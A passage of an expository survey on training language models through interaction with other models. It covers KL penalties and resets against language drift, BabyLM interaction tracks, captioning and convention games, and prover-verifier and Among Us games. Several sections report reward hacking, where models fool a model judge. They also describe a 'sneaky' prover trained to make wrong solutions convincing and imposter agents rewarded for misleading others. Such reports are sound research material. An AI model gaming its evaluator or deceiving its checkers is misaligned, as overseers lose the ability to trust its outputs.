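Noukhovitch and colleagues also applied Elastic Reset to RLHF. They trained the language model LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions, using a reward model fitted to users' votes on StackExchange. Standard training with a KL penalty reduced the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt from 11.0% to 7.8%. With Elastic Reset the share stayed at 11.0%, and the reward rose slightly more. No people judged the answers, so the higher reward might not reflect what people prefer.

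An independent comparison was less favourable to moving averages. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tested several ways to keep a model from losing abilities during RLHF, including a moving-average method from Noukhovitch's work. The methods preserved more of these abilities but also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off in nearly every setting.

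### Tests in recent training

Since 2025, researchers have tested the KL penalty and resets mainly on single models that answer questions or solve problems. Although many developers had dropped the penalty, *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept it for long reasoning runs because it made training more stable. As the model moved further from the original reference model, the penalty came to outweigh the reward and learning slowed. The researchers therefore periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training.

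This reference reset does the opposite of Elastic Reset. Elastic Reset pulls the model back towards its starting point, while a reference reset moves the starting point towards the model. If each phase reached its optimum, the result after $i$ phases would be

$$\pi_i(m)\propto\pi_0(m)\,e^{i\,r(m)/\beta}$$

which is the same as using a single penalty of strength $\beta/i$. In the dog example, two phases would raise "a brown dog" to 0.97. They would strengthen any quirk of the listener in the same way.

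Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested reference resets on four small models that summarised online posts. A larger reward model, used in place of human judgement, compared their summaries with reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78%. They also helped two of the other models and made almost no difference to the fourth. Lowering $\beta$ did not give the same gain, so the formula doesn't fully explain the benefit.

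The researchers think answers that fool a reward model often depend on an exact detail, so a small change would lose the reward. They therefore tried gradient regularisation, which penalises the model for settling where the reward changes steeply. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, using either another language model or a program to check its answers. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the problems.

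| Safeguard | Solved after training with a model as judge | Solved after training with a program as judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty made a huge difference when the model could fool its judge and almost none otherwise. A model listener can also be fooled, so games between agents probably need such safeguards more than maths training judged by a program does. But gradient regularisation may not help with pragmatic drift. A co-trained listener can learn a private meaning so well that the reward no longer depends on exact details, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour stable but wrong solutions.

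In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, removing both the KL penalty and the reference resets greatly reduced reasoning performance in other languages, though the test doesn't show which of the two mattered. Sullivan and Koller cite a report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which found that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning easier to read but harmed performance. None of these recent studies tested whether people could act correctly on a model's messages.

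### Does human data always come back in?

One might object that every safeguard reintroduces human data indirectly, so interaction never really replaces it. The table includes the frozen listener and the reranking of captions from the cartoon-scene game.

| Method | Drift it limits | Human input it needs |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Structural; semantic if the reference model has the same input | The original model, trained on human text |
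| Language-model score | Structural | Human text in the right language |
| Photograph score | Semantic | Photographs with human captions |
| Human examples during play | Structural and semantic | The examples themselves, throughout training |
| Seeded iterated learning | Structural and semantic, but not in the later test | The pretrained agents only |
| Supervised seeded iterated learning | Structural and semantic | Human examples in each teacher phase |
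| Elastic Reset | Structural and semantic | The original model's weights |
| Gradient regularisation | Not tested on language drift | None of its own |
| Reranking a frozen model's captions | Mainly structural | Captions to train the frozen model |
| Frozen listener | Semantic, and pragmatic in part | Human language to train the listener |

The objection is largely right, for the reason given in the counting argument. A code that swaps the meanings of "dog" and "cat" throughout works as well as English and is just as regular. A safeguard can't favour English over this code unless it has some information about English. Gradient regularisation works without human data, so it can't favour English by itself.

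This reliance on human language refutes the strong claim, that interaction can replace human text. It is much weaker evidence against the middle claim, that interaction can replace human labels after pretraining, because the KL penalty, seeded iterated learning and Elastic Reset reuse what a model has already learned from human text, and nobody has to write or rate anything new. Captioned photographs require more human input, and it isn't clear what would replace them when a model gives legal advice or writes a story.

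Pragmatic drift is harder to prevent with existing human text alone. "A dog" and "a brown dog" are both good English and both true of the target, so the text doesn't show that "a dog" fails to identify the target when there are other dogs. Preventing this drift also requires information about how people interpret messages. A frozen pretrained model acting as the listener might provide that information without new labels, but developers would still have to compare its interpretations with people's.

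## Can interaction with another model teach a small model grammar?

The language models in the games described so far had already learned English from text, and the safeguards only kept them from losing it. Some researchers hope that interaction can also help a model learn grammar from less text.

The hope that interaction can teach a small model grammar comes from how children learn. Most children hear no more than 100 million words by the age of 12, while a model such as Llama trains on about 10 trillion, according to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*. Children also talk and find out whether they were understood. Parents rarely correct their grammar directly, but they do say "huh?" when they can't follow. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) explains that this feedback is hard to learn from because it applies to the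 whole utterance and doesn't identify the mistake, which may be a mispronounced word rather than a grammatical error.

### The summarisation game

*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* replaces the pictures of a referential game with text. A round goes like this:

1. The speaker reads a passage and writes a summary.
2. The listener receives the summary and a question about the passage, but never the passage itself.
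3. The listener writes an answer.
4. A program measures how far the answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer, using a score from 0 to 1 called ROUGE-L. This is the speaker's reward.

Both agents are versions of T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters. The listener has already learned to answer questions from 17 datasets, and its weights stay frozen.

A speaker could win by copying out the whole passage, so the researchers made long summaries costly:

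$$\text{score}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{ROUGE}(a,a^*)-\lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|}$$

Here $a$ is the listener's answer, $a^*$ the correct one, $|s|$ the length of the summary and $|c|$ the length of the passage. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A second version replaces the two lengths with $S(s)$ and $S(c)$, where $S(x)=-\log P(x)$ is the surprisal of a text, a measure of how improbable it is to the listener.

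Before training, the researchers checked whether the reward contained information about grammar. They gave the listener damaged passages and counted how often it still answered correctly. Scrambling the words within sentences made it less accurate, and more scrambling lowered its accuracy further. But removing every stop word, such as "the" and "of", lowered its accuracy only slightly.

That small loss helps explain what the length penalty did. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and a summary half as long as its passage earns a ROUGE of 0.60. Its score is $0.30-0.25=0.05$. If the speaker drops the function words, the summary might shrink to 35% of the passage while ROUGE falls only to 0.57. The score would then more than double, to $0.285-0.175=0.11$, even though the English is worse.

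Surprisal works differently, because a missing word makes the next one harder to predict. Suppose "the" has a surprisal of 1 unit and "Moon" after it has 4. Without "the", "Moon" might have 6. Dropping "the" would then shorten the text but raise its total surprisal from 5 to 6.

The trained speakers behaved accordingly. The researchers took a pretrained T5-small and ran the game for 240 steps at five values of $\lambda$, three times each. With no penalty, the listener's answers improved, but the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. With a strong length penalty, the summaries became telegraphic, with fewer function words. At $\lambda=0.5$, one summary of a passage about the Apollo landing sites was just "(31 mi) above the Moon." With the surprisal penalty, the English stayed close to the original model's.

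Grammar did not improve at any setting. The researchers measured it with an automatic error counter and with BLiMP, a test that compares grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which ChapGTP's developers also used. They also trained a speaker from random weights, first on 70 million tokens of text and then by alternating between text and play. In four runs, its reward never rose and its output soon became nonsense.

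### A competition for interactive learners

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on a child-sized amount of text, opened an interaction track in 2025. *BabyLM Turns 3* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) set out the rules. A student model could learn from a larger teacher, but it could receive at most 100 million words, including all text from the teacher, and generate at most another 100 million. The teacher could send text or scores, but the student had no access to the teacher's weights or output probabilities.

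The organisers supplied a baseline for entrants to beat, in which the student, a small GPT-2, continued the opening of a text. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote the continuation to make it grammatical, coherent and relevant, or wrote a new one if the student's made no sense. The student trained first on Llama's versions, and then on pairs in which Llama's version was labelled as better than the student's.

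*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores below. "Human-likeness" includes how well a model's expectations match people's reading times.

| Model | Learned from | Language tasks | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2 with corrections | Text and Llama's rewrites | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
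| Winner of the interaction track | Text and Llama's ratings | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| BLaLM | Text only | 54.4 | 23.6 | 39.0 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | Text only | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Both interactive students had a higher average score than plain GPT-2, but only because they scored higher on human-likeness. They did slightly worse on the language tasks. GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, gained far more from text alone than any student gained from a teacher.

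*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for the next competition, stated that no interaction entry had outperformed the models in the text track. The interaction winner did not beat the best text entry, though it did beat some of the weaker ones. The organisers closed the separate interaction track, partly because of these results and partly because few teams had entered, and now allow teachers in the text tracks.

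The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), trained a GPT-2 student on storytelling rather than grammar. The student continued the same fairy-tale opening 331,200 times, and Llama rated each story from 0 to 3 for readability, coherence and creativity. The reward combined these ratings with a length bonus and a KL penalty. Most standard test scores barely changed. The clearest gain was in tracking which object is in which box, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%.

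The stories improved a lot, at least by Llama's scores. A student trained on 90 million words of text and then through interaction scored higher than one trained on 500 million words of text alone. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that one million words of interaction improved the stories as much as 410 million words of text. But one million words over 331,200 stories is about three words per story, so the million can't include the stories the student wrote. Llama's scores also served as both the reward and the measure of improvement, which favors interaction in the comparison.

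### Better replies without better grammar

Other entrants tried to improve conversation. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a 135-million-parameter model on ten million words of talk between children and caregivers, then compared two ways of improving its replies.

One method used preference pairs to train the model to prefer a fitting reply over a random one. The fitting reply came either from a real child or from Llama playing a child. The other method was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own replies and earned a reward based on one of four measures. The table gives accuracy on pairs of sentences, where guessing would score 50%. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP that uses only words found in recordings of children and caregivers. The last column shows how accurately the model can tell a child's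 real reply from a random one.

| Training after pretraining | BLiMP | Zorro | Real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 65.5 | 64.3 |
| Preference pairs, real children's replies | 55.6 | 64.8 | 68.4 |
| Preference pairs, Llama's replies | 55.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Reward: shares words with Llama's reply | 55.1 | 62.5 | 62.0 |
| Reward: close in meaning to Llama's reply | 56.4 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| Reward: another model's rating | 55.3 | 65.2 | 60.6 |
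| Reward: Llama finds the reply probable | 55.1 | 63.7 | 63.7 |

Only the real children's replies produced a clear gain. It was about four points and appeared only on the test that resembled the training. That method barely counts as interaction, because the model learned from 18,000 recorded exchanges between people and nobody responded to anything it wrote. All four rewards for the model's own replies lowered the conversation score. Padovani and colleagues caution that their reinforcement learning was unstable and that they did not tune it much, so better settings might have done less harm.

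*Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to be an exception. In this study, a student model with 125 million parameters, trained on 100 million words, continued transcripts of telephone calls. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a better reply each time, and the student learned to prefer that reply to its own. The best student scored 75.7 on BLiMP, against 70.5 for the base model. Its score on a combined measure of cohesion, which covers features such as varied vocabulary and consistent tenses, rose from 0.425 to 0.496.

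The grammar gain may not come from the teaching, however. The students differed in the length of text they processed at once, and those built for the longest texts scored only about 56 on BLiMP after the same lessons, 20 points below the best student. That difference is much larger than the five-point gain, so the base model is a fair comparison only if it was built for the same text length as the best student. In a second experiment, with a teacher that used harder language in each round, the BLiMP score fell from 76.0 after the first round to 75.2 after the fifth, although more lessons should have raised it if they taught grammar.

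The conversations were still poor. In a manual check of ten dialogues, the two better students wrote grammatical and cohesive turns but failed on word choice, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. Llama's own turns failed on the same four points.

### Rewards taken from real caregivers

Liu and colleagues studied the responses that children actually get. They trained tiny language models on caregivers' speech, then trained reward models on recorded conversations to predict how a caregiver would respond to an utterance. Each language model learned from one type of response. For models pretrained on ten million words, the share of their sentences that were grammatical changed as follows.

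| Response the reward model predicts | Change in grammatical sentences |
|---|---|
| Reuse of the child's sentence pattern ("I eat", "Mommy eats too") | +6.0 points |
| No request for clarification | +3.1 points |
| Acknowledgement, such as "okay" | +1.7 points (could be chance) |
| Warmth and approval | −3.1 points |
| Staying close to the child's meaning | −6.1 points |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the idea that being understood teaches grammar. Liu and colleagues suggest that caregivers often repeat a child's faulty sentence in correct form. If a child says "he a lion" and the parent answers "yes, he's a lion", the parent has understood, so rewarding the child for getting that response would also reinforce the mistake.

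None of these rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or Zorro, even when the models' own sentences became more grammatical. Both results are possible because a model can make fewer mistakes by keeping to patterns it already handles well. Samples from the model trained with the most successful reward include "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey". The statistical analysis controlled for sentence length, but longer sentences can also follow familiar patterns. These rewards also came from people's recorded responses, so they are closer to RLHF than to a game between agents.

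### A score and a correction

These studies use "interaction" to mean two very different things. In the summarisation game, the speaker learns only how well the listener did, while in the BabyLM example, the student receives a corrected text.

A corrected sentence can carry much more information than a score. A success-or-failure signal carries at most one bit, and Llama's three story ratings, with four possible values each, carry at most $3\log_2 4=6$ bits for a whole story. A corrected ten-word sentence would carry $10\log_2 100\approx66$ bits if each word were one of 100 equally likely choices, and it also shows the student where the mistake was.

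Those extra bits come indirectly from human text, so correction can't show that interaction replaces it. Llama can correct a sentence because it was trained on trillions of words, and the competition's limit counted the words Llama wrote to the student but not the words in Llama's training data. A frozen listener has also learned from human text, but it gives the student only a number. Even with corrections, the student scored slightly below plain GPT-2 on the language tasks.

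### Were the experiments too small?

Supporters of interaction can object that these models were tiny and their training short, which is a good objection for the summarisation game. The speaker trained for 240 steps on about 540,000 tokens, and its BLiMP score was close to chance before the game began, so the test might have missed a modest improvement. The researchers also recommend longer training, more data and other models.

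There is also evidence that a model needs a minimum amount of pretraining before it can learn from rewards. In the storytelling study, a student model pretrained on 20 million words still scored almost zero after training with rewards. The effects of the caregiver rewards were erratic in models pretrained on 100,000 words and steadier in those pretrained on a million or more.

But size can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues also trained their tiny models with an artificial reward that directly scored whether a sentence was grammatical, and scores on both BLiMP and Zorro improved. The reward model had learned from the tests' own sentences, so this result is an unrealistic upper limit. Still, it shows that reinforcement learning can improve models this small on these tests when the reward measures grammar, whereas the realistic rewards mostly measured something else.

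Larger models might not strengthen the case much either. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models already do about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so models can learn most of what this test measures from text alone. A stronger listener would probably also understand more ungrammatical sentences, so its success would reveal even less about the speaker's grammar. A fairer test would give two copies of a student the same human text, let only one of them play, and compare them on constructions that neither had yet learned from the text.

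## Does practice with a model listener make a model easier for people to understand?

Play did little to improve the grammar of small models, but larger pretrained models usually write grammatical English already. Their messages can still be too vague or too long. One captioning model described a picture as "digital art selected for the #", which did not help people find it. Another model used 20 words to describe a bowl that a person had identified in four. A game could correct both faults, because a vague message makes the listener fail and a length penalty discourages long messages. Several research groups have further trained pretrained models with a model listener and then tested them with people.

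### Captions that pick out a picture

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, started with a captioner trained on Conceptual Captions, about three million web pictures paired with the text that websites attach to them. That text often describes little of what a picture shows. In the game, the captioner described a photograph, and a frozen listener, CLIP, had to find it among 100. CLIP had learned to match pictures with text from 400 million examples. The captioner's reward was the log probability that CLIP gave to the right photograph, so nobody had to write new captions.

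The researchers then asked people to pick the right picture from ten similar ones, using a single caption.

| Captions | People, 10 similar pictures | CLIP, 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original captioner | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Captioner after the game | 47.6% | 94.4% |
| Text from the websites | 42.8% | 81.6% |

If each human score is based on 500 choices, the 11-point gain over the original captioner is much larger than chance would likely produce. The lead of about five points over the websites' own text could be due to chance. That text is also a weak standard, because it wasn't written to help people tell similar pictures apart.

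After the game, the captions overlapped less with the websites' text, which lowered their BLEU score from 7.3 to 3.9. A similar fall in the translation game indicated damage, but here the captioner was copying fewer of the flaws in the websites' text. Its most characteristic adjectives changed from words such as "young" and "trendy" to "red", "green" and "blue". Its BLEU score rose from 8.5 to 14.0 on MS COCO, a different collection with captions that people wrote for the pictures, although it had not trained on those captions.

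A caption could be useful even if it was partly false. The captioner wrongly called one cartoon figure a bird but also mentioned a pink nose, which was enough for someone to find the picture.

These results are better than those of the 2020 game with cartoon scenes, where people understood speakers less well when the reward could change the speakers' captioning weights. It probably helped that CLIP had learned from far more human language than the small listener in that game, and that poor web captions left more room for improvement.

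### Shorter messages to a regular partner

When two people refer to the same things repeatedly, their descriptions usually get shorter. Someone might say "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" at first, and just "on the patio" the next time. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* used a game between models to teach this habit.

The speaker and listener were versions of Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters. They saw the same four images and played 20 rounds, with each image as the target five times. In every round the speaker wrote four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed the target from each one. The program labelled the shortest successful description as better than any that was longer or had failed. If the candidates have 12, 8, 5 and 3 words, for example, and the listener fails only on the three-word one, the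 five-word description is labelled better than the other three. The researchers trained the speaker on these pairs with a method similar to Direct Preference Optimization. Unlike in the summarisation game, they did not have to set a penalty per word.

The trained speaker then played with people, using new images. Its weights no longer changed, so it could adapt only through the record of earlier rounds. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while people's success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, abstract figures made of geometric pieces, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also get used to the images as they play, so the rise in success isn't all due to the speaker.

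Comparisons with other versions of the speaker show what each part of the reward did.

- **Success only:** the program ignored length and preferred descriptions that worked to those that failed. People were more accurate with this speaker than with the one that also learned to be brief, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7% during a game.
- **Cost only:** the program preferred shorter descriptions whether or not they worked. On photographs, accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers tested this speaker only with model listeners.

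The paper reports that by the last round people responded 52% faster to messages about photographs and 35% faster to messages about tangrams, but it doesn't specify the baseline for those percentages. Some people played one game with the convention-forming speaker and another with a different speaker, which allows a clearer comparison. In the last round, they responded faster to the convention-forming speaker than to the success-only speaker or to models without this training, but they had no clear preference between speakers in the photograph games.

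The shorter messages kept nouns, verbs and adjectives and dropped words such as "the" and "of". In the summarisation game, this made the English worse for a reader who had only the summary, but here the reader had already seen a fuller description of the same image. People shorten their messages in a similar way.

The researchers describe the method as using no additional human-produced data. The games needed no human examples or labels, but the listener had already practised on 5,000 rounds built from human captions, and for tangrams both agents had learned from descriptions that people wrote in earlier games. None of this material showed people shortening their messages, so the speaker learned to do this from the reward.

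### The same habit from television scripts

Human writing also contains many examples of people shortening their descriptions. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, collected them from 2,000 television scripts. A program found places where a character mentioned something again in fewer words, as when "the Seattle Christmas parade" became "the parade". It then made pairs that labeled the short form as better for a later mention and the full form as better for the first. The models learned from about 21,000 such pairs, along with others for learning to mark repeated mentions, and didn't play any games during training.

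The researchers tested the models in a game with words instead of pictures. The speaker had to describe one of four household objects without naming it, so it could not say "pan" for a dustpan. Each object came up six times. From the first repetition to the last, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and Llama's by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. Accuracy rose in both cases. Without this training, the models often wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept changing their wording. Prompts that only asked for brevity tended to leave the wording unstable.

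People did better, shortening their descriptions to 17.3 characters. The 200 participants wrote for GPT-4o without knowing that their partner was a model. The researchers excluded the 35.5% who kept changing their descriptions and may have misunderstood the instructions, so the comparison is with people who did form conventions. In a pilot with 49 pairs of people, the speakers who formed conventions produced similar results. Hua and colleagues concluded that a model could stand in for human listeners, and they tested their trained speakers only with GPT-4o-mini. The study therefore shows that the models became more concise for another model, but it doesn't directly show that people would find them easier to follow.

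The two studies used different games and listeners, so their percentages can't show whether play or scripts teach the habit better. But the scripts weaken the case for interaction, because people had already supplied the demonstrations for another purpose and a program could find them without anyone adding labels.

### Rewarding each word by where a listener looks

A success reward applies to the whole message and doesn't identify the words that helped. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* tried to get more information from the listener. People's eyes move towards something in a photograph as they hear it described, so a model that predicts these movements can show which words helped.

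The researchers built this listener from Molmo, a model that can point at objects in images. They fine-tuned it on 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements, covering 1,799 descriptions of objects in photographs. After each word of a description, the listener predicted where a person would look next. The speaker, another copy of Molmo, then described objects to this listener, whose weights stayed fixed.

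One reward was based on how far each word moved the predicted gaze towards the target:

$$r_t=\frac{d(g_{t-1},b)-d(g_t,b)}{d(g_0,b)}$$

Here $b$ is a box around the target, $g_t$ is the point where the listener looks after word $t$, and $d$ is the distance from that point to the box. Suppose the gaze starts 200 pixels away. The word "man" brings it to 80 pixels, "in" leaves it there, and "pink" brings it inside the box. The words earn 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Added up over a description of $T$ words, the distances in between cancel:

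$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t=1-\frac{d(g_T,b)}{d(g_0,b)}$$

The total can't exceed 1, however long the description is. Under a plain success reward, every word of a successful description gets the full reward, even words the listener didn't need, and this can favour longer messages.

The researchers also tried a simpler scheme that rewarded the whole description if the gaze entered the box at any point. For comparison, they trained speakers with an ordinary copy of Molmo as the listener. In the human test, people heard each description read aloud and clicked on the object they thought it described.

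| Speaker | People found the object | Words | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before the game | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Gaze listener, reward for any look at the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, distance reward | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary listener, distance reward | 73.9% | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary listener, success reward | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

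The paper's summary combines results from two trained versions of Molmo when it reports that training raised success from 75.2% to 80.0% and cut descriptions from 15.4 words to 4.0. The version that reached 80.0% used 9.5 words, and the version that used 4.0 words was no more successful than Molmo before training. People found the object most often after training with the plain success reward, which used no gaze data and made the descriptions longer.

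Most of the brevity came from the form of the distance reward, since the speaker also produced very short descriptions when trained with an ordinary listener and the same reward. The gaze data seems to have prevented some odd spacing. With the ordinary listener, 53% of the speaker's descriptions contained double spaces, and some had spaces inside a word, which caused errors in the speech program. The researchers suspect that the extra tokens from these spaces gave the model listener more chances to find the target.

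Further tests with a model called Qwen as the listener raise doubts about whether gaze is worth using. A success reward with a fixed penalty per word gave 61.1% accuracy at 9.5 words, compared with 45.7% at 16.4 words before the game. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 88 human descriptions gave 60.3% at 3.3 words. The fine-tuned speaker was more accurate and used fewer words than any speaker trained with the gaze listener, and further training with gaze rewards made it worse. Half of the test sets came from the same collection as the 88 descriptions, which gave fine-tuning an advantage, and the researchers didn't test this speaker on people. But the gaze listener needed recordings for 1,799 descriptions, so in this case the game used much more human data than the demonstrations.

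The method's results also depended on the model. With settings chosen for Molmo, the distance reward lowered the accuracy of another speaker, LLaVA, from 28.3% to 20.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to the lack of tuning for each model.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Understanding a message can also mean being able to tell whether it is right. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged them. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

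In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a prover model only to reach correct answers. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from less heavily trained models.

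The game was meant to prevent this. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. As a helpful prover, it should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. As a sneaky prover, it should write wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

Solutions from both roles then go into the training data for the next verifier, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work again. The prover's reward was

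$$R=\begin{cases}s\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The sign $s$ is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and −1 if it doesn't. If a helpful prover writes a correct solution that scores 0.8 above average, it gets 0.8. An equally convincing wrong solution gets −0.8, and a correct solution that scores below average gets −1. The reward therefore puts being convincing ahead of being correct, which the researchers found made training work better.

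Over successive rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training. OpenAI reports that training with the game produced half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the missing half a "legibility tax". The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

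The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. When the two were the same size, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable. Poor settings might explain both failures. But it makes sense that training with an equally capable verifier would do little to make the prover's solutions clearer.

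In another version, the prover had no roles, and its only reward was the verifier's score. The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds, but contractors judged the solutions no more accurately. This test was a flawed pilot, so it is weak evidence that training on the verifier's score alone fails.

A later study, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), divides the work between two models. A solver first learns to be as accurate as possible, and its weights then stay fixed. A translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a weaker model can check them, without changing the answers. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar division because making the original reasoning easy to follow may limit accuracy.

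### What do the successes have in common?

In the games that helped people, the listener had already learned from human language or behaviour. CLIP had learned from pictures with text, the listener in the repeated image game from human captions, and the gaze listener from people's eye movements. These listeners were not trained further during the games.

The verifier started from a model trained on human-written maths and changed between rounds. But it learned to match known answers, whereas a co-trained listener in a referential game learns to agree with the speaker. If the verifier began to accept some meaningless phrase as a sign of a correct solution, the sneaky prover could use the phrase in wrong solutions, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it. A listener can therefore keep learning during the game without settling into a private code, as long as something other than the speaker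 determines what it should learn.

Each task also had an answer that a program could check, such as a picture, a region of a photograph or a number. This made the reward easy to compute and the human tests easy to score. The human tests changed some conclusions. In the gaze study, one speaker had the best combined score for accuracy and brevity when Qwen was the listener. With human listeners, it succeeded 73.3% of the time, slightly less often than Molmo did before the game.

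### Do the gains extend to other tasks?

There is little evidence that the gains extend to other kinds of tasks. The captioner improved on new collections of photographs, but the task was still captioning. The convention-forming speaker played only image games, and Kirchner and colleagues used a single set of maths problems. They hope that practice on tasks with known answers will make a model clearer on tasks without known answers, but they did not test this.

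Hua and colleagues did test their models outside a game, though the models had learned from scripts rather than from play. The models used official documents to answer questions about public services, such as the rules for registering a vehicle dealership. In 121 of 481 answers, the trained Gemma referred back to something more concisely than the original model did. The original was more concise in 45, and most of the rest were ties. GPT-4o judged only how concise the references were, so the result doesn't show whether people understood the answers better.

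Success and brevity may be the wrong goals for advice. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation* warns that a model could persuade someone to choose a product in a few words by leaving out important information. In an image game, an omitted detail does no harm if the listener still picks the right image, but a listener might identify the right medicine from a recommendation that leaves out the dose. A developer could also make the listener answer questions about the dose and side effects, but someone would first have to decide which questions matter.

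## Can games between language models improve them without human labels?

In the image games, the speaker knew the answer and only had to communicate it. A group discussion is harder to learn from, because each participant may know only part of the answer and one may be lying. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for such discussions without any human examples of play. Other researchers have used word games, poker and board games, and tested whether the practice also helps with tasks outside the game, such as mathematics.

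### Learning to talk in Among Us

Among Us is a video game in which one member of a crew, the imposter, is secretly a killer. In the researchers' version, four crewmates and one imposter move around a small grid of rooms and see only what happens in their own room. The crewmates carry out tasks and can't see anything while doing them, and the imposter kills them one by one. When a crewmate reports a body, the survivors hold a discussion in which each speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens, and then they vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish their tasks, and they lose once only one of them is left.

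The players were copies of RWKV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. A reward for winning gives such a model little information about any single message. A crewmate can identify the imposter and still lose because the others voted for someone else, or win without saying anything useful. But the game program stores the imposter's identity. Before the discussion and after every message, it prompts each living crewmate for the vote it would cast now and records the probabilities. The answers don't affect the game, but the training uses them twice.

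To teach listening, it lowers this loss for each crewmate:

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\log\pi(q\mid\tau)$$

Here $q$ is a vote for the true imposter and $\tau$ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far. A crewmate that gives the imposter a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives 80% has a loss of 0.22. This is ordinary supervised learning, except that the game program supplies the right answer.

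To teach speaking, it rewards a message for changing what the crewmates believe:

$$B_t=\sum_{k}\pi^k(q\mid\tau^k_t),\qquad r_{\text{speak}}=B_t-B_{t'}$$

$B_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates assign to the true imposter. Time $t'$ is just before the message and $t$ is just after it. Suppose Blue is the imposter and the three remaining crewmates assign Blue probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a sum of 0.9. The third crewmate then says that Blue was leaving the room where the body lay. If the probabilities become 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum rises to 1.5 and the speaker's reward is 0.6. A message that cast suspicion on an innocent player and lowered the sum to 0.7 would give the speaker a reward of −0.2. The imposter's reward for speaking has the opposite sign.

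Before training, the model and a larger version with seven billion parameters each won fewer than 20% of their games as crewmates. With both additions, the small model won about twice as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning on the game's rewards, and more than three times as often as the untrained larger model. The researchers then trained imposters to beat these crewmates and trained the crewmates further in response. After several rounds, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

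Most of the improvement came from the listening loss, and adding the speaking reward made only a small difference. Without the listening loss, reinforcement learning soon made a model that could already identify imposters vote for everyone with equal probability. Sarkar and colleagues observe that the model shared its suspicions without being rewarded for it, so better listening was enough to make the discussions useful.

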